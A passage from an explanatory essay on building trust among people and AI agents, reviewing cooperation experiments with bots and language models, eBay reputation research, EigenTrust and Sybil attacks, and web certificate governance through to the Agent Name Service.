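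This single bot significantly raised cooperation compared with the groups that had none. Eventually, more than half of its interventions were introductions, which had done so much harm when bots used them from the start. The difference is that this bot introduced only people who were cooperating and whose neighbours were cooperating too. It also moved towards the edge of the network in later rounds, as people increasingly kept up cooperation themselves.

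Players in the main experiments didn't know about the bots. In an extra condition, Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots, and the chance to drop defectors still worked. A designer may therefore not need to hide such programs, at least when they do something people find useful.

### What people carry over from dealing with a bot

A bot can also affect people's later dealings with one another. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Each person played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or a human, and then ten more with a new partner who really was human. The first partner was always a program, whatever the label, and was set either to always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit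 for tat. This deception let them measure the effect of the label while keeping the partner's behaviour the same.

People cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, and then cooperated less with their next partner, who was human. Their odds of cooperating with this human were 0.48 times those of people who had believed their first partner was human in the first experiment, and 0.74 times in the second. For a person who would otherwise cooperate 60 per cent of the time, this means a fall to about 42 per cent and 53 per cent, respectively.

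The second figure is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were more inclined to suspect that their human partner was also a bot, which could explain some of the effect. Harrell and Traeger had also paired people from the same condition, so two people who had both just played with a selfish partner could make each other less cooperative. When they mixed the pairs in the second experiment, the difference in suspicion disappeared, but cooperation still dropped. Participants who expected to play with a bot also reported less empathy for their partner, which accounted for part of the drop.

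People whose first partner was a tit-for-tat program cooperated more with the next person, although in the second experiment this benefit had faded by the fifth round. People whose first partner always defected began normally with the next person but cooperated less as the rounds went on. These effects were about equally strong whether people thought the first partner was a bot or a human. A badly behaved agent could therefore harm trust between people who never dealt with it.

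Labelling a bot as AI doesn't always change how much people cooperate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people played ten rounds with a bot labelled either human or AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label didn't. However, the players saw only anonymous totals, so they couldn't single out the bot for worse treatment.

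Conversation may also weaken the bias against machines. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated two-player version of the game, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Among those who could chat with their partner, cooperation was no lower with the AI than with a human. People tended to match a human's moves, but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. Cooperating unconditionally with the AI was safe in the experiment because GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, but it would be dangerous with an agent whose operator wanted to exploit people.

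### Language models as the players

If AI agents will make up much of a network, its designer needs to know how they behave with one another. Several researchers have replaced all the human players with language models. The results vary so much between models that it makes little sense to generalize about how AI agents cooperate.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) used the same $0.05 cost and $0.10 benefit as Shirado and Christakis, and let agents change their ties. In mixed groups, a model from the French company Mistral cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time, while Microsoft's Phi-3 never cooperated more than 37 per cent of the time. Telling agents to maximise everyone's wealth raised the average cooperation rate to 93 per cent, from 65 per cent with neutral instructions. Oddly, telling them to maximise their own wealth raised it almost as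 much, to 89 per cent.

Fardnia and colleagues also report more cooperation in random networks, but their groups had only eight agents and played for 16 rounds. In one type of network, the average agent started with 6.25 of seven possible ties, which left almost no new partners to find. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about large networks of strangers.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They placed language models in two networks, of 604 and 625 members, that people had occupied in an earlier experiment. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the shape of the network made little difference to either the model or the people. Part of this agreement comes from the method,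 since they chose Llama 4 from nine models because its average was nearest to the human one.

In the grid-shaped network, cooperation rates varied more among people than among the agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively. A designer who tested rules on these agents would see too few extreme cases, including the habitual defectors the rules are meant to stop.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 models with published human results in several games played without a network. In one game, groups of four contribute to a common pool, and people typically begin by giving about half of what they have and end at about 15 per cent. Of the 11 models with complete results, eight matched the human starting point and none matched the end. Seven gave more in the last round than in the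 first, and only one gave less. A simple program that matched other players' contributions came much closer to the human pattern, with its contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent.

Some of the models' choices had little to do with the game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the instructions listed the two possible actions, the cooperation rate of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell by 58 percentage points. People usually contribute more when players can pay to fine one another, but this option reduced final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Penalties that lead people to cooperate may therefore have no effect on AI agents, or make them cooperate less.

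Bin Tareaf ran all 12 models on a single consumer graphics card, and the other two studies also used freely downloadable models. These are much weaker than the best models companies now sell as agents, which may not have the same faults. Because the models tested differed so widely, designers still have reason to test each model separately, and again after an update.

### Cooperation without trust

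A player can cooperate without trusting anyone. In a network where ties change easily, a defector risks losing partners and a cooperator may attract new ones. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) found that people in such networks were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours were doing, possibly because they wanted to attract better partners. This is closer to assurance than to trust, since the incentives give people a reason to behave well. In Shirado and Christakis's groups, cooperation fell to 36.4 per cent when people could seldom drop a defector, which suggests that much of the good behaviour in the best groups depended on the threat of being dropped.

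Assurance might be enough for Maya, who wants the bicycle to arrive whatever Tom's reasons for sending it. But the games gave players several things she would have to get elsewhere. The software recorded every choice correctly and showed it to the people deciding whether to keep a tie. Each player had one permanent name, so a defector who lost all his partners couldn't return as a stranger. Nobody could falsely accuse a rival of defecting. Shirado and Christakis also list the accuracy of the bots' information among the things they didn't test. The experiments show that exclusion works well once these problems are solved.

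### Who controls the offers

Shirado and Christakis describe their method as a decentralised form of ostracism, because no authority sees the whole network or forces anyone to cut a tie. Someone still has to write the rule that the bots follow. Comparable groups ended at 31.7 and 79.4 per cent cooperation under two rules that differed only in which ties the bots offered to change. A company that ran such a program on a marketplace or social network would have similar power over its members, and its interests might differ from theirs. If it earned more when people made more connections, it would have a reason to prefer introductions, even though the successful bots began by reducing the number of ties.

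Early suggestions can also have lasting effects. Jensen, Busch and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network*, had groups of 25 students search for information by sending one another paid messages. In two of the four groups, a star marked six suggested contacts for each student during the first five rounds. After the stars disappeared, about half of all enquiries still went to those contacts for the rest of the game, which lasted more than 50 rounds. Students in these groups earned nearly twice as much as the others, mainly because they sent more messages. But a self-interested operator could use the same method to steer business towards favoured members, then hide the steering by removing the suggestions.

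Shirado and Christakis told people when a bot made an offer, but this disclosure doesn't let people check how the bot chose whom to recommend or whom to suggest dropping. A person who loses partners this way has nobody to appeal to, because each neighbour chose freely. An outside auditor would need a log of every offer, including refused ones, because the finished network shows only the ties that remain.

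## eBay and file-sharing networks: trust computed from ratings

In the cooperation experiments, software recorded every choice correctly and gave each player one permanent name. An online marketplace has neither advantage, because it depends on buyers and sellers to report how a sale went, and they may lie, stay silent or come back under another name. Researchers have studied these problems closely on eBay, the auction site, and in file-sharing networks, whose members download music and other files from one another's computers.

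### What a good record is worth

In eBay's early years, buyers normally paid before the seller shipped the goods and seldom used escrow, so they relied heavily on the seller's record. After each auction, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. A seller's score was the number of people who had rated her positively minus the number who had rated her negatively, and eBay showed it on every item she listed.

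It is hard to measure the value of a score by comparing sellers, because experienced sellers also tend to describe their goods better and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one dealer, their co-author John Swanson, sell under several names. His usual account had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating, and he opened seven new accounts for the study. He assembled 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell from his usual account and which from a new one. He gave every buyer the same service.

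The usual account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 per cent. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or $1.23 on a typical lot priced at $14.99. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 per cent less to 19 per cent more. Bidders' earlier dealings with Swanson may also explain some of the difference. Counted lot by lot, 24 per cent of bidders on his usual account's lots had previously left him feedback, compared with 11 per cent on the new accounts' lots.

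A seller who kept one buyer's $14.99, sent nothing and had to start again under a new name would then lose $1.23 per sale. He would be worse off after 13 sales, unless he had rebuilt his record by then. But one bad rating would barely change a score of 2,000, so he might cheat many buyers before he needed a new name. Resnick and colleagues had no estimate of how many, so they could not say whether the premium was large enough to deter cheating.

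Resnick and colleagues also found that bad ratings mattered less than they expected. They used fictitious buyers to give three of the new accounts one or two complaints each, then had Swanson sell 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but they suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which hardly differed between the accounts, and never clicked through to the details.

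Those details would have been useful, because in earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5 per cent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller already had one, compared with 0.7 per cent if the seller had none. In 2003, eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings beside the score. Resnick and colleagues cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu which found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after this change.

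### Why almost every rating was positive

About half of eBay's buyers left ratings, but sellers received negative ones only 1 per cent of the time. One reason was that buyers feared retaliation. A seller could answer a complaint by giving the buyer a bad rating, which could hurt a buyer who also sold things because eBay combined the ratings people received as buyers and as sellers. Sellers could also discourage negative ratings by compensating buyers. After one mix-up, a buyer received a cheque for more than he had paid, with a request not to leave a negative comment. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to leave negative ratings when they were deserved.

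Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, traced the distortion to this habit of reciprocating ratings. They studied feedback on eBay and other sites, then ran laboratory experiments that changed how traders received feedback. The changes led to more accurate records, more trust and more efficient trade. For example, a site can hide both ratings until the buyer and seller have each submitted one, so neither can base their rating on the other's. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, and the overall quality of its marketplace improved.

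Even without fear, many dissatisfied buyers leave no rating. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, note that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. A site could pay for ratings, but it usually can't check whether they are honest, and paying buyers when their ratings match can encourage lies. In an example from Loiseau's lecture notes, *Incentives in online systems II* (2016), half of all products are good, and a good product satisfies 85 per cent of its buyers while a bad one satisfies 45 per cent. Even a dissatisfied buyer should expect a 54 per cent chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If she is paid for matching that buyer's rating, she can expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

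A method called peer prediction corrects for this. The site uses each buyer's report to calculate the probability that another buyer will report satisfaction, which is 71 per cent after a good report and 54 per cent after a bad one. The first buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability calculated for what the other buyer actually reported. If others are honest, a dissatisfied buyer can expect a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.76 for lying. The site can add a fixed sum to turn these scores into payments.

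Under this method, buyers can score higher by agreeing to lie. If all buyers always report satisfaction, each scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, but one operator running many of the buyers could easily arrange it.

### Counting the buyers who say nothing

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis treat a buyer's failure to leave a rating as evidence about the seller. Their measure, effective percentage positive, is the percentage of all a seller's sales that led to a positive rating. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and received one negative rating, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 50. They score 98.8 and 98.0 on the usual percentage, which ignores buyers who left no rating, but 80 and 50 on the new measure. Buyers couldn't make this comparison themselves because eBay did not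 show them how many sales had received no rating.

To test the measure, Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search rankings so that some buyers saw more sellers who scored well on it. According to Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles*, these buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than those in a control group. eBay therefore has a financial reason, which individual sellers lack, to care about quality. As Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) explains, a badly treated buyer may think worse of the whole site, so other sellers bear part of the cost.

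But a hidden measure gives the platform more power. A seller who falls in the search results has no public score to dispute, and outsiders can't check whether eBay ranks sellers by quality or by the fees they bring in. If eBay published the measure, sellers would have a reason to pester satisfied buyers for ratings, which could make the measure less informative.

### Starting again under a new name

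An eBay seller with a bad record could register again and begin at zero. This is called whitewashing. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) lists it as one of three main threats to reputation systems, with poor or dishonest feedback and false identities.

In 2001, Friedman and Resnick modelled how the ability to change names affects cooperation. Their players meet at random. Two honest partners earn 1 each, but a player who cheats an honest partner gets 2 and the partner loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can keep cooperation almost complete by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can freely change names, a cheat can collect the 2 and return under a new name, and others will cooperate with him as they do with newcomers.

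To prevent this, changing names has to leave people worse off. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by being honest with established players, who sometimes cheat them. People who traded cards for the game *Magic* by post had a similar custom, in which the trader without a reputation sent his card first. Swanson's new accounts were also at a disadvantage, because buyers offered them lower prices.

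Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. At best, players earn an average of about 1 − α/(2−α) per round, instead of 1, where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. The average is 0.95 if a tenth leave and 0.89 if a fifth leave. The loss falls on honest newcomers because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. It could be large in a network of AI agents if their operators create and retire them quickly.

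An entry fee could replace the dues, but the fee is hard to set when some members are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider players who stay for ten rounds on average, some of them so rich that a fee hurts them only a hundredth as much as it hurts the poor. To stop a rich player from cheating for an extra gain of 1, the fee would have to exceed 100. A poor player expects to earn only 10 from trade, so he would not join.

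They therefore propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one per community, but never learns which identifier is whose. In their paper illustration of the method, the applicant writes her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter. She can now show the letter to others as proof that the new name is her only once-in-a-lifetime identifier for that community. Cryptography can do the same with digital signatures.

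This protects her privacy, but the intermediary still has to know whether two applications come from the same person. For AI agents, it would have to check their principals, because one person can run any number of agents.

### EigenTrust: weighing ratings by who gives them

File-sharing networks had no central company to keep a record, and attackers filled them with fake or broken files. Identifying each bad file couldn't solve the problem because attackers could always make more. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed rating the members instead, and giving more weight to ratings from members who were well rated. It assumed that people who supply good files are also likely to give honest ratings.

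EigenTrust starts with sᵢⱼ, the number of satisfactory downloads that member i has had from member j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. It counts negative totals as zero and divides by the sum over everyone i has rated:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

Each member's ratings therefore add up to 1, and nobody gains influence by giving more praise. But cᵢⱼ is zero both for a stranger and for someone who has sent i ten bad files, so members can't warn one another about a particular cheat.

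A member's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own score. This sounds circular, but a computer can start with rough scores and apply the rule repeatedly until they stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds. The full equation is

t = (1−a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of scores and C is the table of ratings cᵢⱼ. The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns, so each row of Cᵀ lists the ratings one member has received. The list p divides a starting amount of trust among a few "pre-trusted" members, such as the network's designers, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much this starting trust counts.

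A member's score is the share of time that a visitor wandering through the network would spend at that member. At each step, the visitor either follows one of the current member's ratings to another member, with probability 1−a, or returns to a pre-trusted member, with probability a. Google's PageRank uses the same idea to rank web pages.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has four members, only A is pre-trusted, and a = 0.2. A rates only B, and B splits its rating equally between A and C. C and D are working together and rate only each other. If each letter stands for that member's score, the equations are

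A = 0.4B + 0.2

B = 0.8A

C = 0.4B + 0.8D

D = 0.8C.

Substituting the equation for B into the one for A gives A = 0.2/0.68, or about 0.29, and the other scores follow. The table compares this result with the results of changing one or two assumptions.

| Assumptions | A | B | C | D | C and D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 47% |
| B rates only A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
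| B rates only A, and p treats all four members equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| As above, but C rates nobody | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 | 15% |
| As above, but a = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |

B's one mistaken rating gives the colluding pair 47 per cent of all trust. Once the visitor reaches C, she moves back and forth between C and D until she returns to A, which takes five steps on average. If B doesn't rate C, the visitor never reaches the pair and they get no trust. But if p gives every member equal weight, the pair get half of all trust even without a mistaken rating from anyone else.

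When C rates nobody, EigenTrust passes C's trust back to the pre-trusted member, so the group's share is only 15 per cent. Collusion therefore triples the harm from B's mistake. Raising a to 0.5 limits the harm by keeping trust close to A, but this also lowers the scores of honest members who are several ratings away from A.

### How EigenTrust performed under attack

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with about 60 honest members and three pre-trusted ones. When 40 per cent of the members conspired to spread bad files and rate one another highly, 87 per cent of downloads were bad with sources chosen at random, compared with around 10 per cent under EigenTrust. Much of that 10 per cent was due to honest members' mistakes. Without pre-trusted members, the conspirators' scores would have risen sharply.

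Attackers did more damage when they supplied good files as well as bad ones. In a network where conspirators made up about a quarter of the members, they did the most damage by sending good files half the time, which made 28 per cent of all downloads bad. In another simulation, some attackers acted as spies, who supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to promote accomplices who supplied only bad ones. This worked because the system assumed that members who supply good files also rate others honestly. For every 500 good files, the attackers could spread about 5,000 bad ones, twice as many as when each attacker mixed good and bad files.

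EigenTrust also can't stop a member who sends one virus in every hundred files. Maya would face a similar danger from a seller who delivered a hundred cheap items and then kept the money for an expensive one. A score that counts all transactions equally would barely fall after the theft.

### One attacker with many names

In the worked example, D might be a second account belonging to C. The computer scientist John Douceur named this kind of deception a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), and argued that a network can't reliably prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities. Older computer networks had such an authority. In an airline reservation system, as *Distributed Computing Column 43* points out, an administrator has to add each new machine. Engineers could then design the system to tolerate some faulty machines, assuming they would be a small enough share of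 the total. They can't rely on that assumption when an attacker can create unlimited identities.

The postcard experiment showed how easily one person could do this on eBay. Swanson sold from eight accounts, some of the ratings came from fictitious buyers, and nobody told the researchers they had noticed. Researchers have since measured this kind of manipulation in the ratings of AI agents.

EigenTrust was vulnerable because it sent 10 per cent of downloads to members with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn a reputation. An attacker with thousands of disposable names could take over almost all of these downloads and send bad files with no reputation to lose, leaving honest newcomers hardly any chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues suggested that new members should have to solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading text in an image. AI models can now read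 such images, so these puzzles take an attacker little effort.

### Why scores need a starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric scoring rule can stop attackers from using false identities to improve their rank. A rule is symmetric if a member's score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are. Loiseau gives a stronger version, in which a single extra identity is enough to defeat any such rule.

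The reason is clearest when the attacker can create as many identities as there are members. He builds a complete copy of the network, with a false identity for each real member and the same ratings between them. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of ratings, which is the same in the copy and the original, so the false version of the most trusted member gets the same score as the real one, even if no honest person has rated it.

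A rule can avoid this by measuring trust outward from a chosen member. One such method, max-flow, treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and scores each member by how much trust can flow to them from the chosen member. An attacker's false identities add pipes only beyond him, so they can't increase the flow that reaches him. But he can improve his rank by using them to block trust that would have flowed through him to other members.

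PathRank closes this gap because it ranks members by the length of their shortest path from the starting point. Trust reaches the false identities only through the attacker, so they can't be closer to the starting point than he is. Anyone whose shortest path runs through him already ranks below him, so he gains nothing by blocking that path. Loiseau lists PathRank as secure against false identities in both score and rank.

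EigenTrust has a starting point too, but that doesn't make it fully secure. In the worked example, C raises its own score from 0.15 to 0.26 by adding D. The starting point does limit the group's combined score. Even if C added a thousand more false identities, the group would still have 47 per cent of all trust, because trust enters only through B's mistaken rating. An attacker therefore has to fool real members, though AI may also make that easier by producing the friendly messages that win people over.

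### Who chooses where trust starts

Kamvar and colleagues suggest starting with a network's designers and earliest members, who have little reason to destroy what they built. They warn that none of these members must belong to a malicious group, but leave open how to choose them. They also note that the pre-trusted members can keep their status secret. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to bribe or impersonate them, but prevents other members from checking whether the choice was fair.

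Members could instead each choose their own starting point, as open-source programmers do when they decide whose recommendations to accept. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, considers this full personalisation necessary for a reputation system to withstand false identities completely. Maya's scores would then start with Maya, and no central body could sell or distort them. But a new member with no history would have nothing to start from, and would probably have to borrow someone else's starting point.

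In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) instead tries to limit the harm that each malicious member can do. The method doesn't require everyone to agree on whom to trust, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict. A user's worst-case losses grow more slowly than the number of dealings and don't depend on the size of the network. Users still have to accept some losses while the system learns who is reliable.

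Any starting point also leaves out some honest people. C and D might be honest traders in a distant town who have only dealt with each other. Measured from A, they would score zero, just like a pair of false identities, until someone A already trusted, directly or indirectly, risked dealing with them.

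## Web certificates: gatekeepers watched by public logs

Like EigenTrust, the web needs someone to choose where trust starts. When Maya opens her bank's site, her browser has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. It starts from a list of organisations that the browser's maker accepts, rather than from ratings.

### How a browser checks a site

Every secure site has a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner signs messages with the private key, which stays secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. An impostor can make a pair of keys too, so the browser needs evidence that a public key really is the bank's. That evidence is a certificate, a credential in which a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to a particular domain name until a particular date. The process has four steps:

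1. The site's owner proves to an authority that it controls the domain, for instance by adding a code chosen by the authority to the domain's public records.
2. The authority signs a certificate that names the domain and the public key.
3. When Maya connects, the site sends her browser the certificate and signs some fresh data to show that it holds the private key.
4. The browser checks the domain name, the date and the signatures, which must lead back to an authority on its list.

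Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, keep the main lists, and even a large company has to apply to join them. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare applied to all four to become an authority, and its applications were all still pending in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

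Any accepted authority can sign a certificate for any domain, so a site's safety depends on authorities it has never dealt with. If each of 100 authorities had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be almost 10 per cent.

### Why PGP's web of trust stayed small

Phil Zimmermann, who released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, wanted to do without central authorities. In PGP's "web of trust", users sign one another's keys. If Maya has checked Ana's key and Ana has signed Tom's, Maya's software can rely on Ana's signature to accept Tom's key. Maya records separately whether Ana's key is genuine and whether Ana is careful about checking other people's keys, because trust is only partly transitive. GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, normally accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted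 people have signed it.

This took a lot of work, since careful users met in person to compare passports and keys. A newcomer whom nobody had vouched for was in the same position as the two honest but isolated traders in the EigenTrust example. The software was also hard to use. In a 1999 study by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only four of the 12 participants correctly signed and encrypted a message within 90 minutes. The well-connected core of the web of trust never grew beyond tens of thousands of keys.

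Certificate authorities grew much larger because an authority can verify a shop's domain once, and billions of people can then rely on the result without knowing anyone who knows the shopkeeper. But those people all depend on the authority doing its job.

### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept connections to Google's sites from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, and could have read people's email and stolen their passwords.

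DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it told neither the browser makers nor the public. The attack became public in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Most other sites had no such protection.

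Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September. Yet DigiNotar had had a good chance of avoiding this penalty by staying silent. In terms of the merchants' formula, it had a lot of future trade to lose, but q, the chance that news of a breach would end that trade, was low.

### Certificate Transparency, step by step

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system that makes authorities publish the certificates they issue. Chrome has required it for all new certificates since April 2018. It works as follows:

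1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry within a day.
3. The authority puts the receipts in the certificate. Chrome rejects the certificate unless it has receipts from logs run by at least two different operators.
4. Domain owners, or services that they pay, search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

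The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being found out. Detecting such changes relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash.

The log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It then does the same with the four results, and again with the last two. This leaves a single hash, the root, which the operator signs. If any entry changes, so does the root.

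To prove that entry 5 is in the eight-entry log, the operator sends only three hashes: the hash of entry 6, the joint hash of entries 7 and 8, and the joint hash of entries 1 to 4. The checker hashes entry 5, combines it with these three hashes in order, and sees whether the result matches the signed root. The Linux news site LWN works through a similar example and notes that the number of hashes grows logarithmically with the size of the tree. This means a log twice as big needs just one more hash. Eight entries need three because 2³ = 8, and a billion need 30 because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

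A similar proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to a victim and another to everyone else, so people who watch the logs need to compare the roots they receive.

The logs also can't prevent a bad certificate, and they help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for the numerical address of a Cloudflare service without permission, apparently for internal tests. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have caught them earlier, but it found no evidence of misuse. Of the four main list-keepers, only Microsoft accepted Fina, so users of most browsers were never at risk.

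### How browser makers punish an authority

In September 2015, Google's engineers noticed a certificate in the public logs for Google's main domain that Google hadn't requested. Staff at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had created it as a test. Symantec at first reported 23 such certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec searched again and reported another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Without the logs, Google would have had little reason to doubt the first figure.

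In 2017, after an outside researcher found more cases in the logs, Google decided that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's certificates. They had made up over 30 per cent of all valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have cut people off from a large part of the web. Google instead phased them out, finishing in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

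Chrome dropped the certificate authority Entrust even though no attack was known. Google's reasons, quoted in 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024), included six years of "compliance failures" and unmet promises to improve. Under the plan described in RestorePrivacy's *Google Chrome to Stop Loading Sites Using Entrust Certificates in November*, Chrome would reject Entrust certificates whose earliest log receipt was dated after October 2024. This gave existing customers time to move and prevented Entrust from evading the ban by backdating new certificates. Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust, which sold its certificate business, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025). Chrome dropped the two authorities in that headline, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and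 Netlock of Hungary, in 2025 for similar reasons.

This threat does not weaken as the network grows. A medieval merchant could warn only so many people about a cheat, but a browser maker can exclude an authority for all its users with one update. The authority then has almost nothing to sell, because its certificates set off warnings. These cases show that the penalty is severe and that browser makers will impose it even on a very large firm, but not how many lapses the threat has prevented.

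Browser makers have few outside checks. Google makes Chrome, the most popular browser, runs logs and owns a certificate authority, so it decides whether Chrome accepts its own competitors. Businesses can override that decision on their own computers, but an excluded authority can't appeal to any independent body with the power to make a browser accept it again.

### Why certificates now expire sooner

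An authority can revoke a certificate if, for example, someone steals the site's private key, but browsers then need to find out. For years, many browsers asked the authority about each certificate they met, which was slow and revealed to the authority which sites a person was visiting. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes an alternative in which Firefox downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates, at about 300 kilobytes a day, and checks certificates against it privately on the user's computer.

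Expiry dates are more reliable because the browser can check them without contacting anyone else. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody notices, the key remains useful for an average of 199 days under the 398-day limit and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

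CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives a more general reason: a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age, since the domain may have changed hands. An authority may currently reuse its check of who controls a domain for up to 200 days, a limit that will eventually fall to 10. Twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers voted for the change, and five authorities abstained. Shorter lifetimes mean more frequent renewals, which are practical only if software handles them.

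### The Agent Name Service

Several groups want to give AI agents the same kind of credentials. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) introduced one such scheme in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard (Linux Foundation, 2026). The second version, drafted in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), ties an agent to a domain, two certificates and a log.

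To register his selling agent, Tom first proves to a registration authority that he controls his domain. The agent then receives an ordinary web certificate for the domain and a second certificate, from a private authority, that identifies the agent's exact version. The registration authority records the event in an append-only log, and Tom adds a pointer to that entry to his domain's public records. Maya's agent can check only the web certificate, also compare it with a fingerprint in the domain's records, or do both and verify the log entry. Because the log uses a Merkle tree, verifying the entry again takes about 30 hashes in a log of a billion entries.

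Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster could register a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtain a valid certificate for it. ANS alone doesn't prevent this, because the minimum registration requires little more than control of a domain, which the fraudster has. An operator can also supply a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a registered organisation, which would help if someone verified it, but the draft doesn't require one.

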